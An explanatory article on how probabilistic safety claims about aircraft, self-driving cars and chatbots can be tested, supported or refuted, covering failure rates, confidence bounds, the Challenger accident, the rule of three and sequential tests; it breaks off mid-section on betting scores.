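# Refuting probabilistic and statistical safety guarantees with counterexamples

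## What does a probabilistic safety guarantee claim?

A probabilistic safety guarantee is a statement that a system's probability of failure is no higher than a given number. Aircraft certification already uses such limits. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per hour of operation. Researchers now propose similar limits for neural networks, self-driving cars and chatbots.

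The probability in a safety guarantee makes the claim precise and changes what counts as evidence against it. If a manufacturer claims that a braking system never misses a pedestrian, one missed pedestrian refutes the claim. A single miss may be consistent with a claim of at most one miss in a million.

*Formalizing Probabilistic Safety Claims*, an early aviation paper by Herencia-Zapana, Hagen and Narkawicz, formally defines such a claim as a statement that the probability of a certain kind of output lies between two given numbers. Its example is software that warns a pilot when another aircraft is on course to come too close, typically within 5 nautical miles. The software does its geometry perfectly, but its data contain random errors because GPS positions are slightly off and some of the other aircraft's radio messages get lost. How often a "no conflict" answer is wrong therefore depends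 on how often these errors occur.

### Failure rates

Call whatever the system receives an input: an image, a prompt, a set of sensor readings. The input distribution is a rule that gives each input a probability. Some inputs make the system fail, and these form the set of failing inputs, F. The failure rate is the probability that an input drawn at random from the distribution lands in F:

failure rate = Σ D(x), summed over every x in F,

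where D(x) is the probability of input x. (If the system itself behaves randomly, each input counts in proportion to how often the system fails on it.) Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write down the same sum. They call the distribution the "operational profile", a term from software engineering, and point out that the result matches a measure in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, the probability of failing on a random demand.

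The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing inputs, so it depends on how likely they are as well as how many there are. A thousand failing inputs with a probability of one in a trillion each add up to a failure rate of one in a billion, while a single failing prompt that one user in a hundred types gives a rate of 1%. The combined probability of any set of failing inputs is called its failure mass, and the failure rate is the failure mass of the full set. The rate also depends on the input distribution, so it can change while the system stays the same. For example, a camera that fails only in snow has a higher failure rate in Oslo than in Cairo. Nobody can check a claimed rate unless the distribution is stated.

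A failure rate also needs a unit. Zhao (2025) explains in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* that engineers count failures per hour for systems that run continuously, and failures per demand for systems that wait for a signal, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant. The two units are easy to confuse. In their worked example of an automatic braking system, Levy and Perl take the figure of 10⁻⁹ per operational hour from aviation and then compare it with a probability per perturbed image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 in an hour, so 10⁻⁹ per image allows about one misread image in 10,000 hours, which is far weaker than the aviation standard of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

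### Three forms of claim

A universal claim is that the system behaves safely on every input in a stated set. In an annual competition, software tools try to prove or refute such claims about neural networks. A typical task is to show that no change to a picture of a handwritten digit, up to a given size, alters the network's answer. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong result. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a failing input. The organisers run that input through the network, and if it fails, the dispute is settled.

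A rate claim is that the failure rate is below a stated bound, for example that fewer than one random input in a million fails. Zhao distinguishes between whether any small disturbance to an input causes a failure and how probable such a disturbance is under a stated distribution. A rate claim concerns only the probability, so it can be true of a system with thousands of known failing inputs.

A per-input probabilistic claim covers every input, but the guarantee on each one holds only with high probability over the system's own randomness. The classic example is the Miller–Rabin test, which checks whether a large number is prime in rounds, each a short calculation with a randomly chosen trial number. A prime passes every round, while an odd composite number passes each round with probability at most 1/4. The chance that a composite passes twenty rounds and is wrongly declared prime is therefore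 at most (1/4)²⁰, less than one in a trillion. That bound holds for every odd composite number, including one chosen by an adversary.

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, offer a claim of this form for chatbots. A health advice bot, for example, might have a list of responses it should never give, such as a plan for tax fraud. Their certificate bounds the probability of each listed response by a number ε, whatever the prompt. They estimate that a company whose bot handles 10 requests a second, and which tolerates one forbidden response a year, needs an ε of about 10⁻⁹. That is small enough for a single response, since 10 requests a second comes to roughly 315 million a year. But the certificate bounds each response separately, so with a thousand responses on the list, the same ε allows up to about 300 forbidden responses a year. Adding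 up the individual bounds would cover the whole forbidden set, as Emde and colleagues note, but the set is too large to enumerate.

With the same bound, a per-input claim is stronger than a rate claim. If a system fails with probability at most ε on every input, its average failure rate is at most ε under any input distribution. But a rate claim does not imply a per-input claim. A system that always fails on one input in ten million meets a claimed failure rate of one in a million, yet its failure probability on that input is 1, the worst possible violation of a per-input claim. For a deterministic system, the per-input claim is equivalent to the universal claim, because the system either always or never fails on a given input.

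### Where the chance comes from

"Safe with probability 99.9%" could be shorthand for several of these claims, because chance can enter such a sentence from different places.

Chance affects both which input arrives and how the system responds to it. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal today and a full answer tomorrow. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of the US standards institute's work on AI testing, shows why it helps to distinguish these two sources of chance. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of puzzles, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. On the table questions, the models were more consistent when they answered the same question again, and scores varied more from one question to the next. On the logic questions, more of the variation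 was within each question. This difference matters for safety because the same average failure rate can come from a few prompts that fail nearly every time, which an attacker would much prefer, or from many prompts that fail occasionally.

Testing adds another source of chance. Nobody can try every input, so the tester draws a random sample, and a lucky sample can make a bad system look good. *BaB-prob* (2025) describes a method for checking whether a neural network meets a requirement with at least a stated probability when its input varies at random. The method estimates each probability it needs from 100,000 random draws, so unlucky draws could make its verdict wrong. The experiments aimed for a confidence of at least 1 − 10⁻⁴ that this had not happened, and over 99.5% of the problems the method settled reached that level. The verdict needs this confidence level in addition to the stated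 probability, even if the network is deterministic. Certificates from randomized smoothing, a technique that takes a vote over noisy copies of an input, also come with a confidence level.

### Testing a coin

Statisticians have standard tools to account for chance in sampling. Suppose somebody claims that a coin lands heads at most half the time, where heads represents a failure, and a doubter tosses it 20 times. A hypothesis test is a rule, fixed before the first toss, for when to reject the claim. Here the rule might be to reject it if the coin lands heads 15 or more times.

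A fair coin produces 15 or more heads about 2% of the time, so this rule sometimes rejects a true claim. The error level is the maximum allowed probability of rejecting a true claim, and it is chosen in advance. If the two sides settle on 5%, 15 is the lowest threshold they can use, because a fair coin produces 14 or more heads nearly 6% of the time.

Power is the probability that the test rejects a claim that is false by a stated amount. If the coin's true rate of heads is 80%, the test rejects the claim in about 80% of attempts. If the true rate is 60%, the claim is still false, but the test rejects it only 13% of the time. Passing a test is therefore weak support for a claim unless the test had good power against the kind of falsehood that matters.

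A confidence bound uses the same data to set a limit on the plausible values. After 15 heads in 20 tosses, the 95% lower bound on the probability of heads is about 54%, because a coin with a smaller chance of heads would produce 15 or more heads less than 5% of the time. Since 54% is more than half, the claim is rejected. A developer who wants to show that a failure rate is low needs an upper bound instead, which for these tosses is about 90%. The 95% is the confidence level, which is how often bounds computed this way are correct over repeated use.

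### Two numbers in one sentence

Published guarantees often take the form "with 99% confidence, the failure rate is below p". Bensalem and colleagues write it as P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ, where err is the system's error probability, ε is the bound on it, and 1 − δ is the confidence. Levy and Perl discuss a version with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ and a confidence of 99%.

The bound p is an upper limit on how often the system fails. The 99% is how often the procedure that produced the bound gives a correct one. The system's failure rate is a fixed number, either below p or not, so the 99% is not the probability that this particular system is safe, and the remaining 1% is not a share of inputs. From the same test results, the developer can claim a smaller p with lower confidence or a larger p with higher confidence.

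A laboratory that certifies 1,000 systems at 99% confidence should expect up to about ten wrong certificates, even if it does everything correctly. A challenger who shows that one system's failure rate is above p has therefore refuted the claim about that system, but not the 99% confidence level, which is consistent with some certificates being wrong. To refute the confidence level, the challenger would need to show that the same procedure produced too many wrong certificates, or prove that it rests on a false assumption.

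### Why settle for a rate?

Bensalem and colleagues recommend a two-number guarantee of this sort, although they rank it below a plain probabilistic one, and both below a deterministic guarantee that failures are absent. In their account, safety engineers divide into a "binary" camp, which looks for a definite boundary inside which a system is safe, and a "probabilistic" camp, which measures how likely different outcomes are. They joined the probabilistic camp partly because failures of machine learning models are so easy to find. This is a stronger reason than the difficulty of proof, because if failing inputs are known to exist, the universal claim is false and better proof methods cannot establish it.

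He, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, argue for the same change of target for robots and self-driving cars. They propose proving that a system's failure rate, over the distribution of scenarios it will meet, stays below a threshold θ, rather than proving that it is safe in every scenario. As examples of θ they cite 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft and, for self-driving cars, a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per population, which half the respondents in one survey would accept. They consider proof over every scenario impractical because the number of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the surroundings, and because failures are so rare that most data contain little information about them.

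Rare failures are a problem for the new target too, because measuring a very low failure rate takes a great many random tests. He and colleagues accept this, and suggest using formal methods to prove safety in whatever region of scenarios they can handle, and statistics for the rest.

They list three sources of error in such a guarantee: the tested scenarios are a finite sample, the model that generates them may differ from the world, and the system may behave differently in the test than on the road. More tests shrink only the sampling error, which is all that a plain "99% confidence" covers. If the model has too little snow in it, another million tests on the model's roads will not help. In Levy and Perl's scheme, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability and a sampling test then checks the system against it. They note that the resulting certificate does not cover deliberate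 attacks. A failure rate is reasonable to promise when nobody chooses the inputs to cause a failure, but it is only as reliable as the distribution of scenarios used to estimate it.

| Form of claim | What it forbids | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal: no input in the stated set fails | Any failing input in the set | One failing input from the set |
| Rate: fewer than one random input in a million fails | A total failure mass of one in a million or more | Failing inputs whose combined probability reaches one in a million, or too many failures in a random sample, at an agreed error level |
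| Per-input: on every input, the system fails with probability below ε | Any input on which the system fails with probability ε or more | One input that fails too often over repeated runs, at an agreed error level |
| Confidence: the procedure behind a bound is right at least 99% of the time | A procedure that gives wrong bounds more than 1% of the time | Too many wrong bounds over many uses, or proof that an assumption the 99% depends on is false |

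## Can one failure refute a claimed failure rate?

One failure cannot logically refute a claimed failure rate above zero, because such a rate allows some failures. If a chatbot fails on one request in a million and receives a billion requests a day, it fails about 1,000 times a day, and a claimed rate of one in a million is still correct.

A failing input shows that a program can fail, but not the total probability of the inputs that make it fail, as Ray and Thakkar point out in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026). Their example is a cockpit system that warns pilots about terrain. If testers find a combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain at which the warning sounds too late, they have found a real fault, but an authority enforcing a numerical limit still needs to know how often aircraft in the fleet meet those conditions.

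The failure rate is at least the probability of any input known to fail. Ray and Thakkar describe a small program whose inputs are whole numbers, each 10% less likely than the one before. It can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which have a combined probability of 0.0057. If a tester found that the input 60 fails, the failure rate would have to be between about 0.0002, the probability of drawing 60, and 0.0057. This would refute a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000. But any particular prompt or camera image is usually so unlikely that the lower bound is practically zero.

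### Popper's rule

Karl Popper, the philosopher who made refutability the mark of a scientific theory, saw in the 1930s that probability was a problem for his view. If somebody claims that a coin lands heads half the time, and it then lands heads on every toss, everyone would drop the claim in practice. But a fair coin has some chance of producing any finite run of heads, so the run does not contradict the claim. Nor would a longer run, because a defender can always call it an unlucky stretch of a still longer record. For similar reasons, no finite record proves the claim either.

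Popper thought that a claim compatible with every observation was useless to science. He showed that probability claims can have this problem, since a stubborn defender could explain even gravity as a coincidence among randomly moving particles, provided the universe lasts long enough for such a coincidence to occur. Yet physicists do reject probability claims, and they seem to know when to do it. Popper concluded that, in addition to logic, they follow a rule of method against explaining reproducible effects as accumulations of accidents. Under this rule, scientists should treat a probability claim as false if a deviation from it appears whenever someone repeats the experiment.

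To replicate evidence against a claimed failure rate, a challenger has to find the excess of failures again in a fresh random sample. Giving the chatbot the same failing prompt and getting the same bad answer confirms that this prompt fails, but adds no evidence about the rate. If 10,000 random prompts produce 100 failures, and another 10,000 produce about 100 again, the developer cannot attribute the failures to bad luck and keep claiming a rate of one in a million.

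Popper's rule requires a threshold below which probabilities can be neglected, but he declined to fix one. He argued that with enough data the choice hardly matters. If the true failure rate is one in a million, the chance of five or more failures in 10,000 prompts is less than one in a trillion, so 100 failures would refute that rate under any threshold anyone is likely to propose. With only one failure, whether the rate is refuted can depend on the threshold.

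### Improbable events, named in advance

An older principle about single events holds that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), a history of the foundations of probability, traces it to Jacob Bernoulli's book of 1713. The principle is now named after Antoine-Augustin Cournot, who argued in 1843 that probability theory gains empirical meaning only through it. His example was a heavy cone balanced on its tip, which is mathematically possible but which nobody will ever see.

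The contrapositive of Cournot's principle justifies tests like the one for the coin. If the challenger names an event that the claim makes very improbable, and the event then happens, the challenger rejects the claim. Gurevich and Passmore (2011), in *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly*, identify this as the basic idea behind Ronald Fisher's significance tests. The error level of a test is the probability that both sides agreed to treat as negligible.

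Scholars have never agreed much on how small a probability must be before an event can be treated as practically impossible. Bernoulli wanted magistrates to fix the limit. The naturalist Buffon put it at one in 10,000 in 1777. Émile Borel, a French mathematician of the early twentieth century, chose one in a million for human affairs, 10⁻¹⁵ on the scale of the Earth and 10⁻⁵⁰ on the scale of the cosmos.

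The words "in advance" are essential because improbable things happen all the time. *Modernizing Cournot's Principle* (Shafer, 2024) gives the example of an old French lottery that drew five numbers out of 90. There are 43,949,268 possible combinations, so every draw produced a result with a probability of about one in 44 million. If any improbable result counted as a refutation, every draw would prove the lottery crooked. Richard Feynman made the same point with a joke that appears in *Six easy pieces* (Feynman, Leighton and Sands). He told an audience that he had seen a car with the licence plate ARW 357 on his way to the lecture, and asked them to imagine the odds against it.

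Some critics think the lottery refutes the principle altogether. Shafer quotes Persi Diaconis and Brian Skyrms, who call the principle "a remarkably persistent fallacy". He replies by limiting it to a few simple predictions that somebody makes beforehand. A suspicious ticket holder can make one such prediction about a lottery draw, but nobody can make 44 million of them.

Gurevich and Passmore relax the requirement slightly, asking only that the choice of event be independent of the outcome. They argue that a very simple description can show this even after the fact. Their real-world example is Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic county clerk in New Jersey who drew lots for the top line on the ballot. Democrats won 40 of the 41 drawings. If each drawing was like a fair coin toss, the chance of 40 or more wins was about one in 50 billion. Any particular sequence of 41 results is improbable, but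 a suspicious person could easily have written down "the clerk's own party nearly always wins" before the first drawing. The New Jersey Supreme Court suggested changes to the procedure, but nobody punished Caputo.

For a failure rate, the natural event to name in advance is "at least one failure in n random trials".

### The number of trials

If a system fails with probability p on each random trial, it gets through one trial with probability 1 − p and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

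1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Random trials | Chance of at least one failure if the rate is one in a million | Chance if the rate is one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.095 | more than 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.63 | more than 0.999 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.95 | more than 0.999 |

Suppose a system is claimed to fail once in a million trials. If that is true, the chance of seeing one failure in 100 random trials is about one in 10,000, so most people who saw one would reject the claim. One failure in a million trials is about what we would expect if the claim were true, and it is also evidence against some higher rates. If the true rate were one in 100,000, a million trials would produce about ten failures on average, and the chance of seeing exactly one would be about one in 2,200.

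A report of a failure is therefore hard to interpret without n, the number of trials. Suppose a user's first question to a chatbot is an ordinary one, the chatbot gives a dangerous answer, and the user posts a screenshot. The user has some reason for alarm, having seen one failure in one trial. People who come across the screenshot have much less, because users don't post the millions of answers that were fine. With a billion requests a day, someone would have a failure to post even if the claimed failure rate were correct. For these readers, n is the total number of requests made by everyone who would have posted a failure if they had seen one.

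The formula also requires trials drawn at random from the stated input distribution, because a challenger who searches for failures may find one however low the rate is.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Unlike Cournot's principle, Bayesian reasoning takes into account how plausible the claim was before the trial, and it often makes a single failure even stronger evidence against the claim.

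Suppose a developer presents an argument that a system fails once in a million trials. An outsider gives 99% credence to the argument being sound, and 1% to its being flawed, in which case the true failure rate is 1 in 100. The first random trial is a failure. By Bayes' theorem, the outsider should multiply each credence by the probability of that failure:

flawed: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

sound: 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000001

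The failure multiplied the odds that the argument is flawed by 10,000, the ratio between the two failure rates. This raised the outsider's credence in a flaw from 1% to 99%. To still think the argument more likely sound than flawed, the outsider would have needed to be more than 99.99% sure it was sound before the failure.

Should anybody be that sure of a safety argument? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that people rarely should. They were writing about catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. When a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they point out, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the probability that matters is

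P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

In one example, a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion if its argument is sound, P(X | A). The chance that the argument is flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The chance of a flawed argument and a catastrophe together is therefore one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be about a thousand times more likely to be the explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

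They also collected evidence on how often experts make mistakes. One statistical estimate is that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers got the scrutiny that those in top journals get. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though such mistakes can endanger a patient's life. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11% of the statistical results contained an error. None of these rates comes from safety arguments, and they say that no reliable statistics exist for risk assessments. But compared with these rates, a 1% chance of a serious flaw in a safety argument does not look excessive, and 0.01% looks very optimistic.

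When a report puts a risk at one in a billion, nearly any error that matters means the true risk is higher, because it can't be much lower. For ordinary probabilities, Ord and colleagues accept that a flawed argument could have put the risk too high or too low. Flaws also matter much less for modest claims. If a report puts a risk at 10%, a small chance of a mistake might change that to 10.001%.

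A claimant can defend against this kind of doubt by offering a second, independent argument for the same rate. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws really are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. Someone who started with that probability and then saw a failure on the first trial would think it about equally likely that both arguments were flawed or that at least one was sound.

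The weak point of the calculation is the rate of 1 in 100 under a flawed argument, which I simply stipulated

 for the sake of the example. If a flawed argument only meant a true rate of two in a million, a failure would merely double the odds of a flaw. Safe trials before the failure matter too. Each one slightly favours the lower rate, and after about 460 of them a failure would leave the two hypotheses level. That would not rescue the claim, however, because a rate of 1 in 500 would then explain the record much better than either. A fuller calculation would spread the 1% over many possible rates.

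Regulators face the same problem with new aircraft. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, supposes that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, and that the other 10% have one of 10⁻². A passenger who knows nothing else about a new model then faces a risk of up to about one in 1,000 per flight, nearly all of it from the possibility that the certificate is wrong. On these numbers, a model that crashed on its first flight would be about 11,000 times more likely to be bad than good. Strigini adds that a record of uneventful flights rightly lowers the risk estimate.

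### The Space Shuttle

NASA lost the Space Shuttle Challenger and its crew in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight. Feynman sat on the commission that investigated. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, begins by noting that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman observed that, at management's rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

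The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 1 − 0.99999²⁵, or 0.00025, under management's figure, and 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 0.22, under the engineers' figure. A test with an error level of 5%, 1% or even 0.1% would reject management's claim. A test using Buffon's limit of one in 10,000 or Borel's of one in a million would not, so even here the result depends on the threshold.

The probability of 24 safe flights followed by a loss is about 0.0079 at the engineers' failure rate and 0.00001 at management's, a ratio of nearly 800. By Bayes' rule, someone who initially gave the engineers a 1% chance of being right and management 99% should have been almost 90% confident in the engineers after the accident.

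Most of that ratio comes from the accident. The 24 safe flights had barely favoured management's estimate, since a Shuttle with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster on each flight would get through 24 flights 79% of the time. NASA officials still treated past success as evidence of safety. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

Feynman also found evidence against the claimed failure rate of 1 in 100,000 in the flights that had landed safely. Hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. On one flight the erosion had reached a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. He argued that if the claimed rate were true, NASA should have seen a string of perfect flights, whereas a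 much higher rate would show up early as troubles and near failures.

### Was the Shuttle singled out after the event?

People discuss the Shuttle's claimed failure rate because Challenger was lost. Many other machines have claimed failure rates, but commissions don't investigate the ones that work. Suppose there were 4,000 launch programmes, each with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and 25 flights behind it. On average, one of them would have had a disaster, and an investigator who looked only at that one would reject a true claim.

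The objection is sound in principle, but its strength depends on how many comparable programmes there have been. There have been far fewer than 4,000 programmes for launching people into space. If there had been 100, the chance that at least one would suffer such an early loss would be about 2.5%, which is still low enough to reject the claim at an error level of 5%, though not at 1%. In the Bayesian version, the objection is that a starting credence of 1% in the engineers' view might be too high if nearly all claims like management's were true. Strigini thinks expensive analyses behind such claims turn out to be wrong rather often.

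Management's figure was a probability of losing the vehicle and its crew, so the claim itself, rather than the details of the accident, determined which event to test. The number 25 did come from the accident, but a sceptic could have avoided that problem by promising before the first launch to reject the claim if NASA lost a Shuttle within 100 flights. If the claim were true, that rule would have had a 0.1% chance of rejecting it. Challenger would have triggered the rule. Shafer would have the sceptic place an imaginary bet beforehand. At odds that were fair by management's figure, a bet on a loss within 25 flights would have paid about 4,000 times the stake.

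The rival figure was also independent of the Challenger accident. A range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The comparison would have been much less impressive if someone had invented the rival rate after the accident to fit one loss in 25 flights.

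Flights after Challenger tested the claimed failure rate on data that wasn't selected because of a failure. The Shuttle flew another 110 times, and NASA lost Columbia in 2003. At management's claimed rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of another loss in those flights was about 0.1%. NASA had also redesigned the boosters after Challenger, which should have made the Shuttle safer than the one management had described.

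Rejecting management's figure does not establish the engineers' figure, because a first loss on the 25th flight is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 7. According to the space-history site collectSPACE, a later NASA study put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. NASA's *Shuttle Risk Progression* draws on 30 years of Shuttle experience, so these estimates benefit from hindsight. If they are right, the engineers underestimated the risk by a factor of about ten, and the programme had a 7% chance of reaching its 25th flight without losing a crew.

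## How many random tests does it take to refute or support a failure rate?

Suppose a developer claims that a chatbot fails on at most one request in a million. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a challenger can usually refute the claim with a few tens of thousands of random requests. If the claim is true, the developer needs about three million random requests without a failure to support it.

### Supporting the claim

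The developer runs n random trials and sees no failures. If the failure rate were p, such a clean record would have a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is below p, this probability must be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n ≈ 3/p, which is called the rule of three. Supporting a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million failure-free trials, and supporting a bound of one in a billion takes about 3 billion. At ten requests a second, the first test takes three and a half days and the second takes nine and a half years.

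Doctors use the rule in the other direction. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advises surgeons who have never had a particular disaster in n operations to remember that its probability could still be as high as 3/n, which is 1% after 300 operations. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, as in the tables for safety engineers in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015).

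Supporting a very low failure rate can take an impractical amount of testing. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest that a self-driving car might have to meet a target of 10⁻¹⁰ fatal events per mile. By the rule of three, supporting that rate would take 30 billion miles without a death, or 1,500 times the distance Waymo's cars had driven on public roads when the paper was written.

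A true claim can also fail this test. If the chatbot's real failure rate is half the claimed limit, it has a 22% chance of getting through 3 million trials without a failure. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. A developer who wants to pass reliably needs a system whose failure rate is far below the claimed limit, or a longer test that allows a few failures.

### Refuting the claim

The challenger can use a shorter test: run 148,000 random trials and reject the claim if two or more fail.

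If the rate is exactly one in a million, the highest the claim allows, the expected number of failures is 0.148. The probability of no failures is 0.8624 and of exactly one is 0.1276. That leaves 0.0099 for two or more, so the error level is just under 1%. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the expected number of failures is 14.8 and the probability of fewer than two is about six in a million, so the power is above 99.99%.

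This is about the largest sample in which two failures are enough to reject the claim at a 1% error level. A challenger who needs only 99% power can use about 66,400 trials. Rejecting the claim after a single failure in 10,000 trials also has a 1% error level, but only 63% power.

Refuting the claim takes fewer trials than supporting it here because the challenger needs only a couple of failures, and at the true rate failures occur about once every 10,000 trials. The developer has to run enough trials that a rate of one in a million would probably have produced a failure. The number of trials needed to support a claim therefore depends on the claimed rate, while the number needed to refute a badly false claim depends mostly on the true rate.

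The advantage disappears as the true rate approaches the claimed one. For the one-in-a-million claim, the table shows the smallest fixed test with a 1% error level and 95% power.

| True failure rate | Random trials needed | Failures needed to reject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 47,500 | 2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 776,000 | 4 |
| 2 in a million | 22.7 million | 35 |
| 1.1 in a million | about 1.65 billion | about 1,750 |

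When the true failure rate is only 10% above the claimed rate, the challenger has to distinguish between, say, 1,650 expected failures and 1,815. Chance moves such counts by about 40 in either direction. Halving the gap between two nearby rates roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to distinguish them.

Developers have the same problem when the true rate is just below the limit. *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, calculates how many animals an inspector must sample when 1% of them have a bad outcome. The inspector needs 29,799 animals for an expected 95% upper bound of 1.10%, and 113,244 for one of 1.05%.

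### Exact bounds for any number of failures

The rule of three covers only clean records. The general method is due to Clopper and Pearson, who published it in 1934. After k failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound is the rate p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 5%:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. The 95% lower bound is the rate at which k or *more* failures would have a probability of 5%. Statisticians call these bounds exact because they come from the binomial formula itself, with no approximation. Their real confidence level is at least 95%, and often a little higher because failures come in whole numbers.

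With no failures (k = 0), the upper bound is the rule of three. If the developer plans a test that allows one failure, supporting the one-in-a-million claim takes 4.7 million trials, and allowing two failures takes 6.3 million. If the challenger finds two failures in 148,000 trials, the 99% lower bound is 1.004 in a million, which only just contradicts the claim. Fifteen failures in the same number of trials, about what a true rate of one in 10,000 would produce, give a lower bound of one in 20,000, or 50 times the claimed rate.

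*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a camera system that must miss fewer than 0.2% of stop signs. A test on 100,000 pictures of stop signs supports this with 99.99% confidence only if the system misses fewer than 149. A system right at the 0.2% limit would miss 200 on average.

### Stopping when the result looks good

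All these calculations assume that the number of trials is fixed in advance. Suppose the challenger instead repeats the calculation after every trial and stops as soon as there are enough failures to reject the claim at the 1% level. One failure is enough in the first 10,050 trials, two in the first 148,000, three in the first 436,000, and so on. If the rate is one in a million, each of these events has a probability of about 1%, but the challenger rejects the claim if any of them happens, so the chance of a false rejection within the first million trials is about 3%.

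Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who keeps checking an ordinary significance test is certain to reject a true claim eventually.

The developer can abuse a fixed test too, by discarding the record after each failure and starting again. A system with a failure rate just above one in a million has nearly a 5% chance of completing 3 million trials without a failure on any one attempt. Over 20 attempts, the chance of at least one clean record is about 64%.

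Statisticians have known about this problem since at least the 1940s, when William Feller noticed it in research on extrasensory perception. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. The problem also affects automated systems. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) examines software that generates answers, checks them, and releases one as soon as a significance measure looks good enough. The paper compares this rule to p-hacking and proves that it does not control the rate of bad releases.

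Yet it seems wasteful to forbid early stopping. If the first 1,000 trials contain 30 failures, nobody needs the other 147,000.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald designed a test in which the tester checks the results after every trial. It compares two specific failure rates, here the claimed rate of one in a million and the rival rate of one in 10,000. The tester tracks the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far under the rival rate divided by their probability under the claimed rate.

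The ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 100, because a failure is 100 times as likely under the rival rate. Each success multiplies it by 0.9999/0.999999, a reduction of about 0.0099%, because a success is slightly less likely under the rival rate.

The tester chooses in advance the probability α of rejecting the claim when it is true and the probability β of accepting it when the rival is true. The tester stops the test and rejects the claim when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, or stops and accepts it when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α). If α and β are both 1%, these limits are 99 and about 0.0101.

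If the true rate is one in 10,000, Wald's test ends after about 20,000 trials on average, usually at the second failure. The fixed test with the same power needed 66,400. Wald's test needs fewer because it can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

The word "accept" is misleading, however. With no failures, the ratio falls to the lower limit after about 46,400 trials, and the test accepts the claim of one in a million. But by the rule of three, that many trials without a failure only support an upper bound of about one in 15,500. A rate of one in a million fits the data much better than one in 10,000, but many rates in between fit nearly as well.

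### Betting against the claim

Wald's test requires a stopping rule, but testers sometimes run out of money or get a new idea halfway through. A betting score doesn't need a stopping rule. The challenger starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on every trial, at odds that are fair if the failure rate is one in a million. The betting score is the money the challenger has at any moment.

One such bet uses the same numbers as Wald's ratio. It multiplies the money by 100 at each failure and shrinks it by about 0.0099% at each success. If the rate is exactly one in a million, the average result of one trial is

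0.000001 × 100 + 0.999999 × 0.999901 = 1.

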